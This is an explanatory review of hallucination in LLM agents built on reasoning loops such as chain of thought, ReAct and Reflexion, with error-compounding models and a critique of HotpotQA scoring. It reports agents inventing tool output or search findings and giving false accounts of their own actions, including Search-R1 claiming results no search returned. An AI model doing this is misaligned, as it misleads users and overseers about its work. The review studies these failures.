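# Hallucination in LLM agents built on reasoning loops

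## What hallucination, step-by-step prompting and reasoning loops are

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large body of writing, and it absorbs a great deal of information about the world, unevenly and with no record of where any of it came from. If a user asks for the height of a mountain, the model will produce a fluent sentence with a number in it. The sentence reads the same whether the number is right or wrong, and researchers call the error a hallucination when it is wrong. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives the usual short definition, "plausible yet nonfactual content", and adds that the term has little to do with its medical sense of perceiving something without an outside stimulus.

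For agents, a slightly wider definition works better: a hallucination is a model's statement of fact that is false, or that no source available to the model supports. The definition includes sources because an agent has them. An agent is a system that acts, observes the effect and adapts what it does next. One built on a language model can run a search, read the result and search again. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". The harness is ordinary computer code that builds the prompts, runs the tools, keeps track of the state and repeats the cycle until the task is done. A scaffold, or architecture, is this code together with the prompts and the tools. An observation is text that a tool or environment returns to the model. A trajectory is the full record of one run, from the first thought to the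 answer.

### Four kinds of hallucination

One question in HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, is roughly "What is the elevation range of the region into which the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends?" (An orogeny is an episode of mountain building.) This is a multi-hop question, one whose answer combines facts from two or more documents. One article gives the region, the High Plains, and another gives its elevation range, about 1,800 to 7,000 feet. Suppose a museum puts an agent on its help desk to answer questions like this, and the agent's instructions give it the persona of Iris, an automated assistant whose only tool is Wikipedia search.

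A factual hallucination is a statement that contradicts the facts about the world or has no support in them, such as Iris telling a visitor that the High Plains top out at 3,000 feet. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) includes unverifiable claims as well as contradicted ones, so citing a geological survey that nobody can trace would also count. A faithfulness hallucination contradicts or goes beyond the text that the model received. For example, Iris might have the right article, which gives 7,000 feet, in its context but answer 9,000.

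These two kinds often coincide, but not always. If the article contained a mistake and Iris copied it, the answer would be faithful but false. If Iris instead corrected the mistake from its training without saying so, the answer would be true but unfaithful. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* made this division prominent, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still uses it. Earlier usage was less settled. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) records that some researchers took the source text itself as the "fact", which makes factuality and faithfulness the same thing, while others meant world knowledge. The older terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" are also still in use. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the input. In Cossio's example, an article reports that the US drug regulator approved an Ebola vaccine, and the summary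 says the regulator rejected it. An extrinsic hallucination conflicts with the training data or with reality.

An agent can also produce a tool hallucination, which means it calls a tool that does not exist, uses an irrelevant tool as if it were suitable, or invents a tool's output. For example, Iris might call an elevation database that nobody installed, or write out search results without running a search.

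A persona hallucination is output that contradicts or adds to the identity the developer assigned, or a false claim the model makes about itself or its actions. For example, Iris might mention a childhood in Pueblo, or tell the visitor that it compared two articles when the trajectory contains only one search. The second example is similar to tool hallucination, and one run can easily contain both. It is a tool hallucination if the model adds a made-up search result to the run as if a tool had returned it, and a persona hallucination if the model gives the visitor a false account of the search Iris did.

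Iris could also reply that it found no figure. Declining to answer, or reporting that the answer is unknown or the task impossible, is called abstention. It is not a hallucination, but some common measures score it the same way. One is exact match (EM), the share of answers identical to a reference answer after simple text clean-up. Under EM, "I don't know" and an invented elevation both earn nothing.

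### From a direct answer to a written chain of reasoning

In direct prompting, the model gives its answer immediately. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) calls this standard prompting and describes its common "few-shot" form, in which the prompt gives a few solved examples, each a question followed by its answer, and then the new question. For the Colorado question, the model outputs only the range in feet, so a reader can't see what connection, if any, it made between the orogeny and the High Plains.

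Chain-of-thought prompting adds written intermediate steps between the question and the answer in each example, and the model imitates the pattern. In one of the original examples, a man with 5 tennis balls buys 2 cans of 3. The written steps multiply 2 by 3 and add the result to the first 5 before giving the answer, 11. Wei and colleagues wrote eight such examples by hand for most of their arithmetic tests. They offer several reasons why the method might help, including that splitting a problem into steps allows more computation for problems that need more steps, and that the written steps give a reader some idea of where an error occurred. However, they treat how fully a model's computation can be characterised as an open question.

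With a chain of thought, the model responds to the Colorado question by generating a sentence that places the eastern sector in the High Plains, then one that gives the region's elevation, then the answer. Both sentences come from the model's training, and no outside source has confirmed them. If the first names the wrong region, the second may well give a correct elevation for the wrong place.

Self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced, runs the chain many times and takes a vote. Ordinary "greedy" decoding picks the likeliest next token at every point and so yields one chain. Self-consistency samples instead, with some randomness, and gets m different chains. Chain i consists of a reasoning path rᵢ and a final answer aᵢ. The method throws the paths away and returns the answer that occurs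 most often:

argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a), for i = 1, …, m

where 1(·) is one when the condition holds and zero otherwise. If eleven of twenty chains end in 1,800 to 7,000 feet and the other nine scatter, the eleven win. The underlying hypothesis is that correct lines of reasoning tend to agree on their destination more than incorrect ones do. It is only a hypothesis about tendencies, of course: a mistake that the model makes consistently will win the vote too. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, which is why Wang and colleagues restrict it to problems with a fixed set of possible answers.

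### Bringing in text from outside

The simplest way to give a model evidence is single-shot retrieval. The system searches once, usually with the user's question as the query, and adds the passages it finds to the prompt for the model to use in its answer. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, though that term also covers more elaborate versions. Two-hop questions are hard for single-shot retrieval because the query may lack a term needed to find the second fact. The Colorado question does not contain the words "High Plains", so a search on its wording may well return the article on the orogeny and miss the one with the elevation.

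Even when a model has the text, it may not stick to it. *ALR²* (2024) includes an example based on another HotpotQA question, about which device besides the Apple Remote can control the program that Apple first designed the remote for. The program is Front Row, and the answer is the keyboard's function keys. A model had to extract the relevant facts from a long context and then reason from them. It listed as a retrieved fact that the Siri Remote also works with Front Row, a claim that doesn't appear in the supporting passages, and so answered "Siri Remote".

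ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, lets the model search more than once and write between searches. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, gave the model three actions. The action search[entity] returns the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, or a list of similar titles if no such page exists. With lookup[string] the model gets the next sentence on the page that contains the string, much like the find function in a browser, and finish[answer] ends the run. The Colorado question is one of the worked examples that they wrote by hand for the prompt. In condensed form it goes like this:

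| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the orogeny, then the region, then the region's elevation | search[Colorado orogeny] | A period of mountain building in and around Colorado |
| 2 | Nothing yet on the eastern sector | lookup[eastern sector] | It reaches into the High Plains |
| 3 | Next, the elevation of the High Plains | search[High Plains] | The name covers two separate regions |
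| 4 | The American region is the relevant one | search[High Plains (United States)] | The land climbs from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet |
| 5 | That is the range in question | finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft] | None |

Yao and colleagues derived their other prompts by deleting parts of runs like this one. Deleting the actions and observations leaves a chain of thought, and deleting the thoughts leaves an "act-only" agent, which searches without writing out its reasoning. Keeping only the question and the answer gives direct prompting. All versions of the Colorado example end in the same correct answer because people wrote them to do so. They differ in where the 7,000 feet comes from, and only the versions with a search contain retrieved text that a reader could check the figure against.

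The formal statement is short. At step t an agent has a context, which is everything it has seen and done so far:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

where each o is an observation and each a an action. A policy π(aₜ | cₜ) gives the probability of each possible next action in that context. In an ordinary agent aₜ comes from a set A of things that affect the environment, here the three Wikipedia commands. ReAct enlarges the set to Â = A ∪ L, where L is the space of language, so that writing a sentence becomes one of the available actions. Such a sentence, âₜ ∈ L, is a thought. It leaves the environment alone and returns no observation. All it does is lengthen the context:

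cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ)

After a search, by contrast, the context gains both the action and an observation that the model did not write. In a blog post also called *ReAct*, Yao and Cao (2022) explain that reasoning is meant to guide the choice of action, and the results of actions are meant to inform the reasoning. But the notation also shows that once a false thought enters the context, every later step conditions on it as well as on the genuine observations.

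Because L is unlimited, learning a policy over Â from scratch would be very hard. Yao and colleagues therefore used a model already trained on language, Google's PaLM-540B. They left its weights unchanged and, for HotpotQA, put six hand-written trajectories in the prompt. In question answering, thoughts and actions alternate strictly. In longer tasks, such as finding objects in a simulated house, the model can generate a thought at any step, but most steps have none. Yao and colleagues also combined ReAct with self-consistency, which takes a vote over chains of thought, in two ways. One method starts with ReAct and switches to the vote if ReAct has produced no answer after a set number of steps (seven on HotpotQA). The other starts with the vote and switches to ReAct if the leading answer has fewer than half the votes.

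*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) adds an outer loop to these methods. It uses a chain-of-thought or ReAct agent as the actor, an evaluator that scores the finished trajectory, and a language model that reads the trajectory and score and writes a short criticism. The criticism goes into a memory, which usually holds one to three of them. The actor then retries the task with that memory in its prompt, and the cycle repeats, without changing any model weights, until the evaluator passes the result or the attempts run out. If Iris had chosen the wrong one of the two High Plains, the criticism might tell it to check for regions that share a name.

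Much depends on the evaluator. On HotpotQA, Shinn and colleagues used exact match against the reference answer, so the agent learned after each attempt whether it had been right. A help desk has no reference answer. In the simulated house, they used a cruder signal that doesn't need one. It triggered a reflection when the agent repeated an action and got the same response for more than three cycles, or when it took more than thirty actions.

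### From the prompt into training

The original ReAct experiments mostly used a prompt to set up the loop and left the model's weights unchanged. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes two later shifts. From about 2023, developers trained models on records of tool use, so the models learned when to call tools and how to format the calls. FireAct did this with ReAct-style interleaved reasoning and action. Since 2024, developers have relied more on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a reward that depends on how it went, and training makes the successful patterns more likely. Search-R1 applies this to reasoning mixed with search, and ReTool applies it to the choice between calling a tool and relying on what the model already knows.

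Reasoning models, which developers train to produce long reasoning before they answer, need no worked examples to write out their steps. Many models can also emit a tool call in a fixed format that the scaffold recognises and runs. Together these abilities give something very like ReAct without a ReAct prompt. A run in *TIMA* (2026) shows the form, again with the Apple Remote question. Markers enclose the model's reasoning, other markers enclose its search query, and the documents come back as a labelled block of information. (The first document to come back is about the Siri Remote, the same red herring as before.)

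Reasoning models do not automatically interleave reasoning with tool use. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes models that have a code tool but keep reasoning in text, or run code only once at the end as a check. They need further training to interleave the two. Developers must also choose whether to keep earlier reasoning in the model's context. In *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on a family of models with "interleaved thinking", everything the model writes in one turn, including its reasoning, goes back into its context for the next. This preserves ReAct's rule that a thought stays in cₜ₊₁. A scaffold that strips out earlier reasoning would leave the model with its past actions and their results but not the reasons for those actions, and would remove false thoughts along with useful ones.

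### Where in a loop errors can arise

The four kinds of hallucination classify a statement by what it conflicts with. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, classify by the stage at which the error occurs. In their model the agent cannot see the true state of the world and keeps a belief state, bₜ, its working picture of the situation. From bₜ and the goal it forms a plan, turns the plan into an action, takes in an observation, writes to memory and updates the belief. Systems with several agents also pass messages. Each stage has its own errors, which the museum example can illustrate:

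| Stage | What happens there | A possible error by Iris |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Interpreting the goal, splitting it up, planning | Planning to look up the elevation of Colorado as a whole |
| Execution | Choosing a tool and filling in its parameters | Calling a tool that does not exist, or adding a "units" setting that the search lacks |
| Perception | Turning what the environment returns into an observation | Misreading a figure on a scanned map |
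| Memory | Storing, changing and retrieving information | Retrieving an elevation saved for a different plateau |
| Communication | Passing messages between agents | Handing a second agent the wrong region as if it were confirmed |

Lin and colleagues divide some stages further. In one of their examples of a tool selection error, a user wants sights to visit in Kyoto and the agent calls a plausible but nonexistent "get Kyoto travel info" tool instead of the real one, which has another name. In the corresponding tool calling error, the agent finds the right tool but adds a language parameter that the tool does not have. An error at any stage can affect later steps, because the next belief state builds on it. If Iris accepts the wrong region at step 2, its answer will be wrong even if all its later searches work.

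Lin and colleagues use the word broadly. In their scheme, an agent hallucinates if it plans a picnic on a fixed budget and forgets to add up the costs, or if it recommends a restaurant full of very spicy dishes for a meal with elderly relatives. Under the narrower definition, which requires a false or unsupported statement of fact, the picnic plan is bad but not a hallucination. The same set of trajectories would therefore yield more hallucinations under their definition than under the narrower one. None of their five categories is specific to persona, however. When Iris brings up a childhood in Pueblo, every search in the run may have gone well and the elevation may be correct to the foot.

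## Theoretical reasons why a loop can lower or raise fabrication

An agent that writes between searches makes more statements than a model that answers immediately, so it has more chances to state something false. But each statement may be less likely to be false, because the agent can look things up. Whether a loop lowers or raises the rate of hallucination depends on which effect is larger.

### Why a loop might lower the rate

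A model may know every fact a question requires and still fail to combine them in one go. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-V3 answered directly and put the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" at 2 or 3 in ten separate attempts. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and found the one D. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in models that were given a dictionary pairing words with numbers and asked to sum several entries. Without written steps, even very large models could not reliably add more than six entries. With reasoning, R1 added over 100 and GPT-5 added 2,176.

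In both tasks the model already has all the information it needs. Written steps cannot supply a fact that the model never learned, although the line between unlearned facts and those that are hard to recall is blurry. The survey *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that extra deliberation can improve a model's recall without changing its weights.

Search can supply facts the model lacks. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, the share of arbitrary facts a model gets wrong after its initial training on text is at least about the share that appear exactly once in that text. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. With search, a single indexed page is enough to answer such a question. But the page has to exist, the query has to find it, and the model has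 to stick to what the page says, which did not happen in the Front Row example.

A loop also gives the model a chance to notice a mistake. If Iris opens the article on the wrong High Plains, the text may make the error obvious. This helps only if the model finds contrary evidence and changes its answer in response.

### A simple model of compounding errors

Suppose that each of n steps introduces a false fact with probability e, and call a run contaminated if it contains at least one. The chance that every step is clean is (1 − e)^n, so

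P(contaminated) = 1 − (1 − e)^n

An agent with a search tool can be less likely to fabricate than a chain of thought from memory, even if it takes more steps. For illustration, if each step from memory has a 10% chance of introducing a false fact, a four-step chain has a 34% chance of containing at least one. If search lowers that chance to 3% per step, an agent that takes eight steps has a 22% chance.

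For the general case, let the closed-book chain have n₁ steps with error rate e₁, and the tool-backed loop n₂ steps with error rate e₂. The loop is contaminated less often when

(1 − e₂)^n₂ > (1 − e₁)^n₁

Taking the n₂-th root of both sides and rearranging gives the break-even condition:

e₂ < 1 − (1 − e₁)^(n₁/n₂)

In the example, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.9^(1/2), or about 0.051. Above that error rate per step, the extra steps add more error than the search tool removes. When the rates are small, the condition is roughly n₂e₂ < n₁e₁, so a loop with twice the steps needs about half the error rate. If e₂ stays at 0.03, the loop is less likely to make an error than the four-step chain for up to 13 steps, and more likely from 14 steps on.

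Sinha and colleagues use the same formula for success on long tasks and state that it assumes the error rate is constant and independent from step to step, and that the model never corrects itself. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) formalizes the no-correction assumption as the condition that extending a wrong text never brings it closer to the right one.

It is also not obvious what n should count. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, criticise a version of the argument that applies the formula to every word fragment. At a 1% error rate, only 37% of 100-fragment outputs would be correct, which is hard to square with models that write coherent pages. They propose two error rates, a high one for the k fragments that carry a key decision and a very low one for the rest:

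P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

The same reasoning applies to agents. If only two of Iris's eight steps commit it to a fact, with a 3% risk each, and the others are safe, the contamination rate is 6% rather than 22%. However, Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two rates together on one benchmark, so their model works better as an objection to the simple formula than as a replacement for it.

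### What changes when errors are correlated

Relaxing the two assumptions changes the numbers a good deal:

| Assumption | Four closed-book steps, e = 0.10 | Eight tool-backed steps, e = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, no correction | 34% | 22% |
| The steps in a run are all true or all false together | 10% | 3% |
| Independent errors, and the model corrects half of them | 19% | 11% |

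Errors may be correlated because they share a cause. A model that lacks information about Colorado's geology may get all four facts wrong in the same run and none wrong in a run about Paris. For a given average error rate, this concentrates the false facts in fewer runs, which can reverse the comparison. If the closed-book errors always occur together while the tool errors remain independent, the chain from memory has a false fact in fewer runs than the loop does (10% against 22%), and the loop's break-even falls from 0.051 to 0.013.

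Self-consistency also fails when errors share a cause. Arbuzov and colleagues point out that reasoning slips tend to differ from sample to sample, while a knowledge gap tends to produce the same error in all of them. They cite a gain of 17.9 percentage points from self-consistency on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but expect little help on questions that only require recall.

One error can also cause the next. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes/no questions about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights. GPT-4 denied that 9,677 is prime and explained that 13 × 745 = 9,677 (the product is 9,685). In a fresh session, GPT-4 recognised 87% of its own false supporting claims as false, and ChatGPT 67%, so ignorance alone can't explain them. Zhang and colleagues argued that the models produced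 these claims to fit answers they had already given, since both began with "Yes" or "No" over 95% of the time, before doing any working.

This result is now mostly of historical interest. The correct answer was "Yes" for every prime-number question and "No" for all the others, so a bias towards one word could produce very low accuracy. Even in 2023, asking for step-by-step reasoning removed the errors on senators and cut them to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. However, about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed claim. Writing the reasoning first avoids a premature "No", but a false sentence partway through can do the same damage. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes the mechanism as association, in which a false premise strengthens the learned link to a false continuation.

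Sinha and colleagues later tested the causal claim directly. They had models keep a running sum over many turns and edited the record of earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfectly accurate when given a long, correct history, but became less accurate when the history contained mistakes. Qwen3 models in thinking mode did not become less accurate, even when every earlier answer was wrong. However, the measure counts a turn as correct if the latest update is correct, whatever total it started from, so the result shows that thinking prevented additional errors but not that it repaired the old ones.

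The most direct recent figures for factual claims come from *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), which checked long answers written without tools. A claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one, and the ratio rose with model size. Despite the paper's title, larger models did better in both situations, though they improved less after an unsupported claim. The rate of unsupported claims after a supported one fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the largest, which implies a fall from about 80% to 50% after an unsupported one. Some of the correlation may reflect difficult subjects, but this is less likely to explain all of it because the correlation also appeared within answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims.

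A run is contaminated from its first false fact, so snowballing raises the number of false facts but not the number of contaminated runs, and the formula for contamination stays the same. The formula would change if the first error became more likely as the run got longer, and there is some evidence that it does. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy on repetitive tasks stays nearly perfect up to a certain length and then falls faster than it would with a constant error rate. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that inserted blocks of text harmed a model's running count of its steps far more than its work on each step. An agent's context fills up with search results, so assuming a constant e probably underestimates how often long runs are contaminated.

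### What changes when the model can correct itself

If the model catches and repairs each false fact with probability c, the error rate that matters is e(1 − c), and the break-even condition becomes

e₂(1 − c₂) < 1 − (1 − e₁(1 − c₁))^(n₁/n₂)

But a model that reviews its work can also replace a true fact with a false one. If it does so with probability d, review helps only when ec > (1 − e)d. At e = 0.10, c has to be more than 9 times d. At e = 0.03, it has to be more than 32 times d, because there are about 32 true facts for every error. At that error rate, a review that corrects half of all errors would still make the tool-backed agent worse if it spoiled more than about 1.5% of the true facts.

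The evidence on c is not very encouraging. In *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) traced individual claims through long chains of reasoning about internet protocol documents. In answers that ended in a hallucination about facts the model had probably seen in training, it adopted 46% of its own false claims, corrected 42% and rejected 13%. These figures cover only answers that went wrong, so they probably understate correction in general. Editing the reasoning to fix an error reversed only 22.5% of the hallucinated outcomes. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) cite work in which reflection mostly confirms the answer the model already has, and a chain can also repeat a flawed step. Most of this evidence concerns models rereading their own text. An observation brings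 in new information, so c could well be higher in a loop with a working search tool.

### Why a failed search invites a guess

So far e has been fixed for each step, but it also depends on whether the model answers when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that training and grading both push it to guess. If a grader gives one point for a correct answer and zero otherwise, a guess with probability p of being right scores p on average. "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way, and developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods.

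Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of a guess is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p > t. Suppose Iris's search finds nothing and its best guess at the elevation has a 20% chance of being right. Under exact match the guess earns 0.2 on average. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points and the same guess earns −2.2, so Iris should abstain.

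Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this on 4,326 short factual questions. They had each of four models answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. For GPT-5, this lowered plain accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, but with a one-point penalty for errors, its score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a method that prevents many false answers. The experiment shows that plain accuracy rewards guessing, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in current models comes from this incentive.

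Search does not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues note in the 2025 paper that binary grading "still rewards guessing whenever search fails", and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* adds that some questions have no findable answer however well a model searches. An ordinary search tool adds to the problem because it returns its best matches even when none is relevant. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) removed from a Wikipedia index the passages needed to answer 557 questions, then ran seven search agents on it. When they changed the tool to report, with a short explanation, that it had found nothing reliable, average abstention for Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 24% to 84%, and wrong answers fell from 65% to 11%.

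Search-R1 abstained less than 1% of the time even then. Its training rewarded exact matches and gave no reward for answering "unknown". In 72% of Search-R1's wrong runs after a refusal, its reasoning reported a finding that no search had returned. This is what the incentive argument predicts, but Search-R1 also differs from the other agents in ways other than its reward.

Claude Opus 5.5 also rarely abstained, but its guesses were much better. On the single-fact questions it was right from memory 46% of the time after a refusal and wrong equally often. Under exact match that is worth 46 points out of 100 more than abstaining, and with a one-point penalty it is worth nothing. (The automatic scoring probably overstates the errors somewhat.)

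A required format can have the same effect without any reward. If the scaffold accepts only a number in the elevation field, Iris can't abstain, so it enters the most likely number even when that number is probably wrong. Similarly, if a step must contain a tool call, Iris has to make one even when no tool fits.

### Predictions that experiments can test

A fair test changes one thing and keeps the model, questions and grading the same. Yu and colleagues looked for a comparison of this kind in which a single change improved reasoning and reduced factual reliability, and found none among 58 sources. That leaves the trade-off unproven, not refuted. The arguments above make more specific predictions:

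| If this is right | An experiment should find |
|---|---|
| Written steps help the model combine facts it already has | The largest gains on questions whose separate facts the model can state when asked one at a time |
| Observations replace recall | A larger advantage for search on rare facts, which disappears when the index lacks the answer |
| Errors compound | More contaminated runs as the number of fact-bearing steps grows, with the loop losing its lead near the break-even rate |
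| Early errors cause later ones | More false claims after an inserted false thought than after a true one of the same length |
| New evidence makes correction possible | More repairs after a contradicting observation than after a bare request to reconsider |
| Rewards and formats encourage guessing | More abstention after failed searches when "unknown" earns credit or fits the format, and more unsuitable or invented tool calls after training that rewards only completed tasks |

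## What HotpotQA and other multi-hop benchmarks measure

Much of the evidence on reasoning loops comes from HotpotQA, the set of Wikipedia questions that includes the Colorado example. A HotpotQA score measures how often a system's final answer matches a reference answer. A higher score does not necessarily mean less hallucination, because a system can hallucinate and still match the reference answer, or miss it without hallucinating.

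### How HotpotQA works

For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) collected 112,779 questions from paid crowd workers. Using the English Wikipedia of 1 October 2017, they paired articles whose opening paragraphs were linked. A worker read both paragraphs, wrote a question meant to require both, and marked the sentences that support the answer.

Most HotpotQA questions are bridge questions, in which an entity that the question doesn't name connects the two paragraphs needed to answer it. For example, to find out when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, a reader first has to identify him as Thom Yorke. The rest are comparison questions, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more basketball teams. *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023) reports that 80% are bridge questions and 20% are comparison questions.

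HotpotQA's evaluation questions are not a random sample of those collected. Yang and colleagues reserved for training 18,089 mostly single-hop questions and another 56,814 that their own models answered with confidence. The evaluation questions came from the rest, including the 7,405 in the public development set, which many later papers use for testing.

Researchers run these questions in three settings. In one, the distractor setting, the system receives the two paragraphs that the worker saw, mixed with eight others that resemble the question. In another, the full-wiki setting, it has to find the right paragraphs among the openings of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million. Switching from the distractor to the full-wiki setting roughly halved the 2018 baseline's score on bridge questions, from 59 to 30, but lowered its score by only about four points on comparison questions, which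 usually name both entities.

In the third, the question-only setting that Yao and colleagues used for ReAct, the model gets no paragraphs and must rely on memory or search Wikipedia. The choice of setting affects which errors can occur. In the distractor setting, the model nearly always has the evidence, so a wrong answer usually means that it misread or ignored the text. In the question-only setting, the model may never see the evidence.

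### Exact match and F1

Before the comparison for exact match (EM), a program removes capitals, punctuation and articles such as "the". Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision P is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, recall R is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, and

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

One HotpotQA question asks which actress Ethel Houbiers dubs into French. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, point out that the reference answer is "Salma Hayek Pinault", although "Salma Hayek" is just as good. The shorter name gets an EM of 0. Both of its words are in the reference, so P = 1, and they cover two of the reference's three words, so R = 2/3. This gives

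F1 = 2 × 1 × (2/3) / (1 + 2/3) = 0.8

F1 is more forgiving than EM, but it measures word overlap, not truth, so a false answer can score higher than a true one. The reference for the Colorado question is "1,800 to 7,000 ft". If Iris, the museum's assistant, gives the false answer "1,800 to 9,000 ft", three of the four words match and F1 is 0.75. If it gives the true answer as "about 1,800 to 7,000 feet", three of its five words match, so P is 0.6, R is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67.

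### Why an answer score is not a hallucination rate

Four possible runs on the Colorado question show how far the two can diverge:

| What Iris does | Final answer | EM | F1 | Does Iris invent anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a made-up plateau as the region, then gives the right range from memory | 1,800 to 7,000 ft | 1 | 1 | Yes, the plateau |
| Accurately copies a page on which an editor mistyped the upper figure | 1,800 to 6,000 ft | 0 | 0.75 | No |
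| Reads the right page and words the answer differently | about 1,800 to 7,000 feet | 0 | 0.67 | No |
| Finds nothing and abstains | I found no figure | 0 | 0 | No |

Only one run contains an invented fact, and it is the one EM marks as correct. Counting every EM failure as a hallucination would give a rate of 75%. The second run does end in a factual hallucination, since its answer is false, but a more careful reader of the same page would have made the same mistake. Yao and colleagues found real instances of the first and third cases when they read HotpotQA trajectories by hand.

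As a partial remedy, HotpotQA also asks systems to pick out the supporting sentences. Its joint EM gives a point only if both the answer and the set of sentences match exactly. In the distractor setting, Yang and colleagues' baseline scored 44% on answer EM but only 12% on joint EM. However, joint EM is very strict (crowd workers reached only 52%), and a system can pick the right sentences without having used them. Work on search agents often leaves out the supporting-sentence task. For example, *ReSearch* (2025), which trains a model to search, uses only the questions and answers for evaluation.

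### Shortcuts, memory and old labels

A correct answer also doesn't show that the system took the intended steps. Yang and colleagues judged from a sample of 100 questions that about 6% needed only one of the two paragraphs. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) concluded that far more questions can be answered without combining paragraphs. They trained a model that reads each paragraph separately, and it scored 67 F1 in the distractor setting, when the best systems scored about 70. On bridge questions, graduate students scored 87 F1 with all ten paragraphs and 82 with one of the two necessary paragraphs missing.

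One question asks for the former name of the animal that a reserve in the Congo protects. Only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so there is no need to find out which animal the reserve protects. Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by hand:

| Type of bridge question | Share |
|---|---|
| Needs both paragraphs | 27% |
| Needs only one, because the other paragraphs contain no plausible rival answer | 35% |
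| Needs only one, because part of the question is redundant | 26% |
| Is an ordinary single-hop question | 8% |
| Has a wrong or ambiguous reference answer | 4% |

This criticism applies less to agents, because questions in the 35% group may well become multi-hop when an agent has to search all of Wikipedia, which describes a great many animals. The redundant and single-hop questions, about a third of the sample, stay easy. An agent can skip a hop on these, make up an account of it, and lose no points. *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How...* (Tang, Ng and Tung, 2020) found that several leading models of the time answered HotpotQA questions correctly but failed many of the sub-questions.

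A model can also answer HotpotQA questions from memory, without searching. With direct prompting and no tools, PaLM-540B matched 28.7% of the reference answers exactly, slightly more than the 27.4% it matched with ReAct. A model can learn these answers in training from Wikipedia, which is legitimate, or from the HotpotQA questions and answers themselves, which have been public since 2018. A score without search doesn't show which source the answers came from. Either way, the more answers a model has memorized, the less HotpotQA shows about whether a search loop supplies missing facts.

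The reference answers also become outdated. Yao and colleagues found one question about the size of a hotel that had grown since 2017. Their ReAct agent looked up the current figure, which did not match the label. A model trained on old enough data could match that label and score better than an agent with up-to-date information.

Vendrow and colleagues looked for bad questions more systematically by giving samples from fifteen benchmarks to several leading models and inspecting by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They found problems with up to 30% of the examples in the three reading-comprehension sets, which included HotpotQA. Most of these questions had more acceptable answers than anyone could list. The method misses any faulty question on which every model's answer matched the label, so the true share could be higher. A gap of a few points between two strong systems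 may therefore reflect differences in wording more than in knowledge.

### 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue

Two later datasets were designed to make the intermediate steps necessary. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Duong Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduces 2WikiMultihopQA, which has 192,606 questions generated from templates. The questions draw on Wikipedia and on Wikidata, a database that stores facts as triples such as (La La Land, distributor, Summit Entertainment). For bridge questions, a program joins two triples and checks that the first article mentions the bridge but not the final answer. Each question comes with its triples, so a grader can check the steps as well as the answer. Some questions combine a bridge with a comparison, such as whether the director of *La La Land* or the director of *Tenet* was born first.

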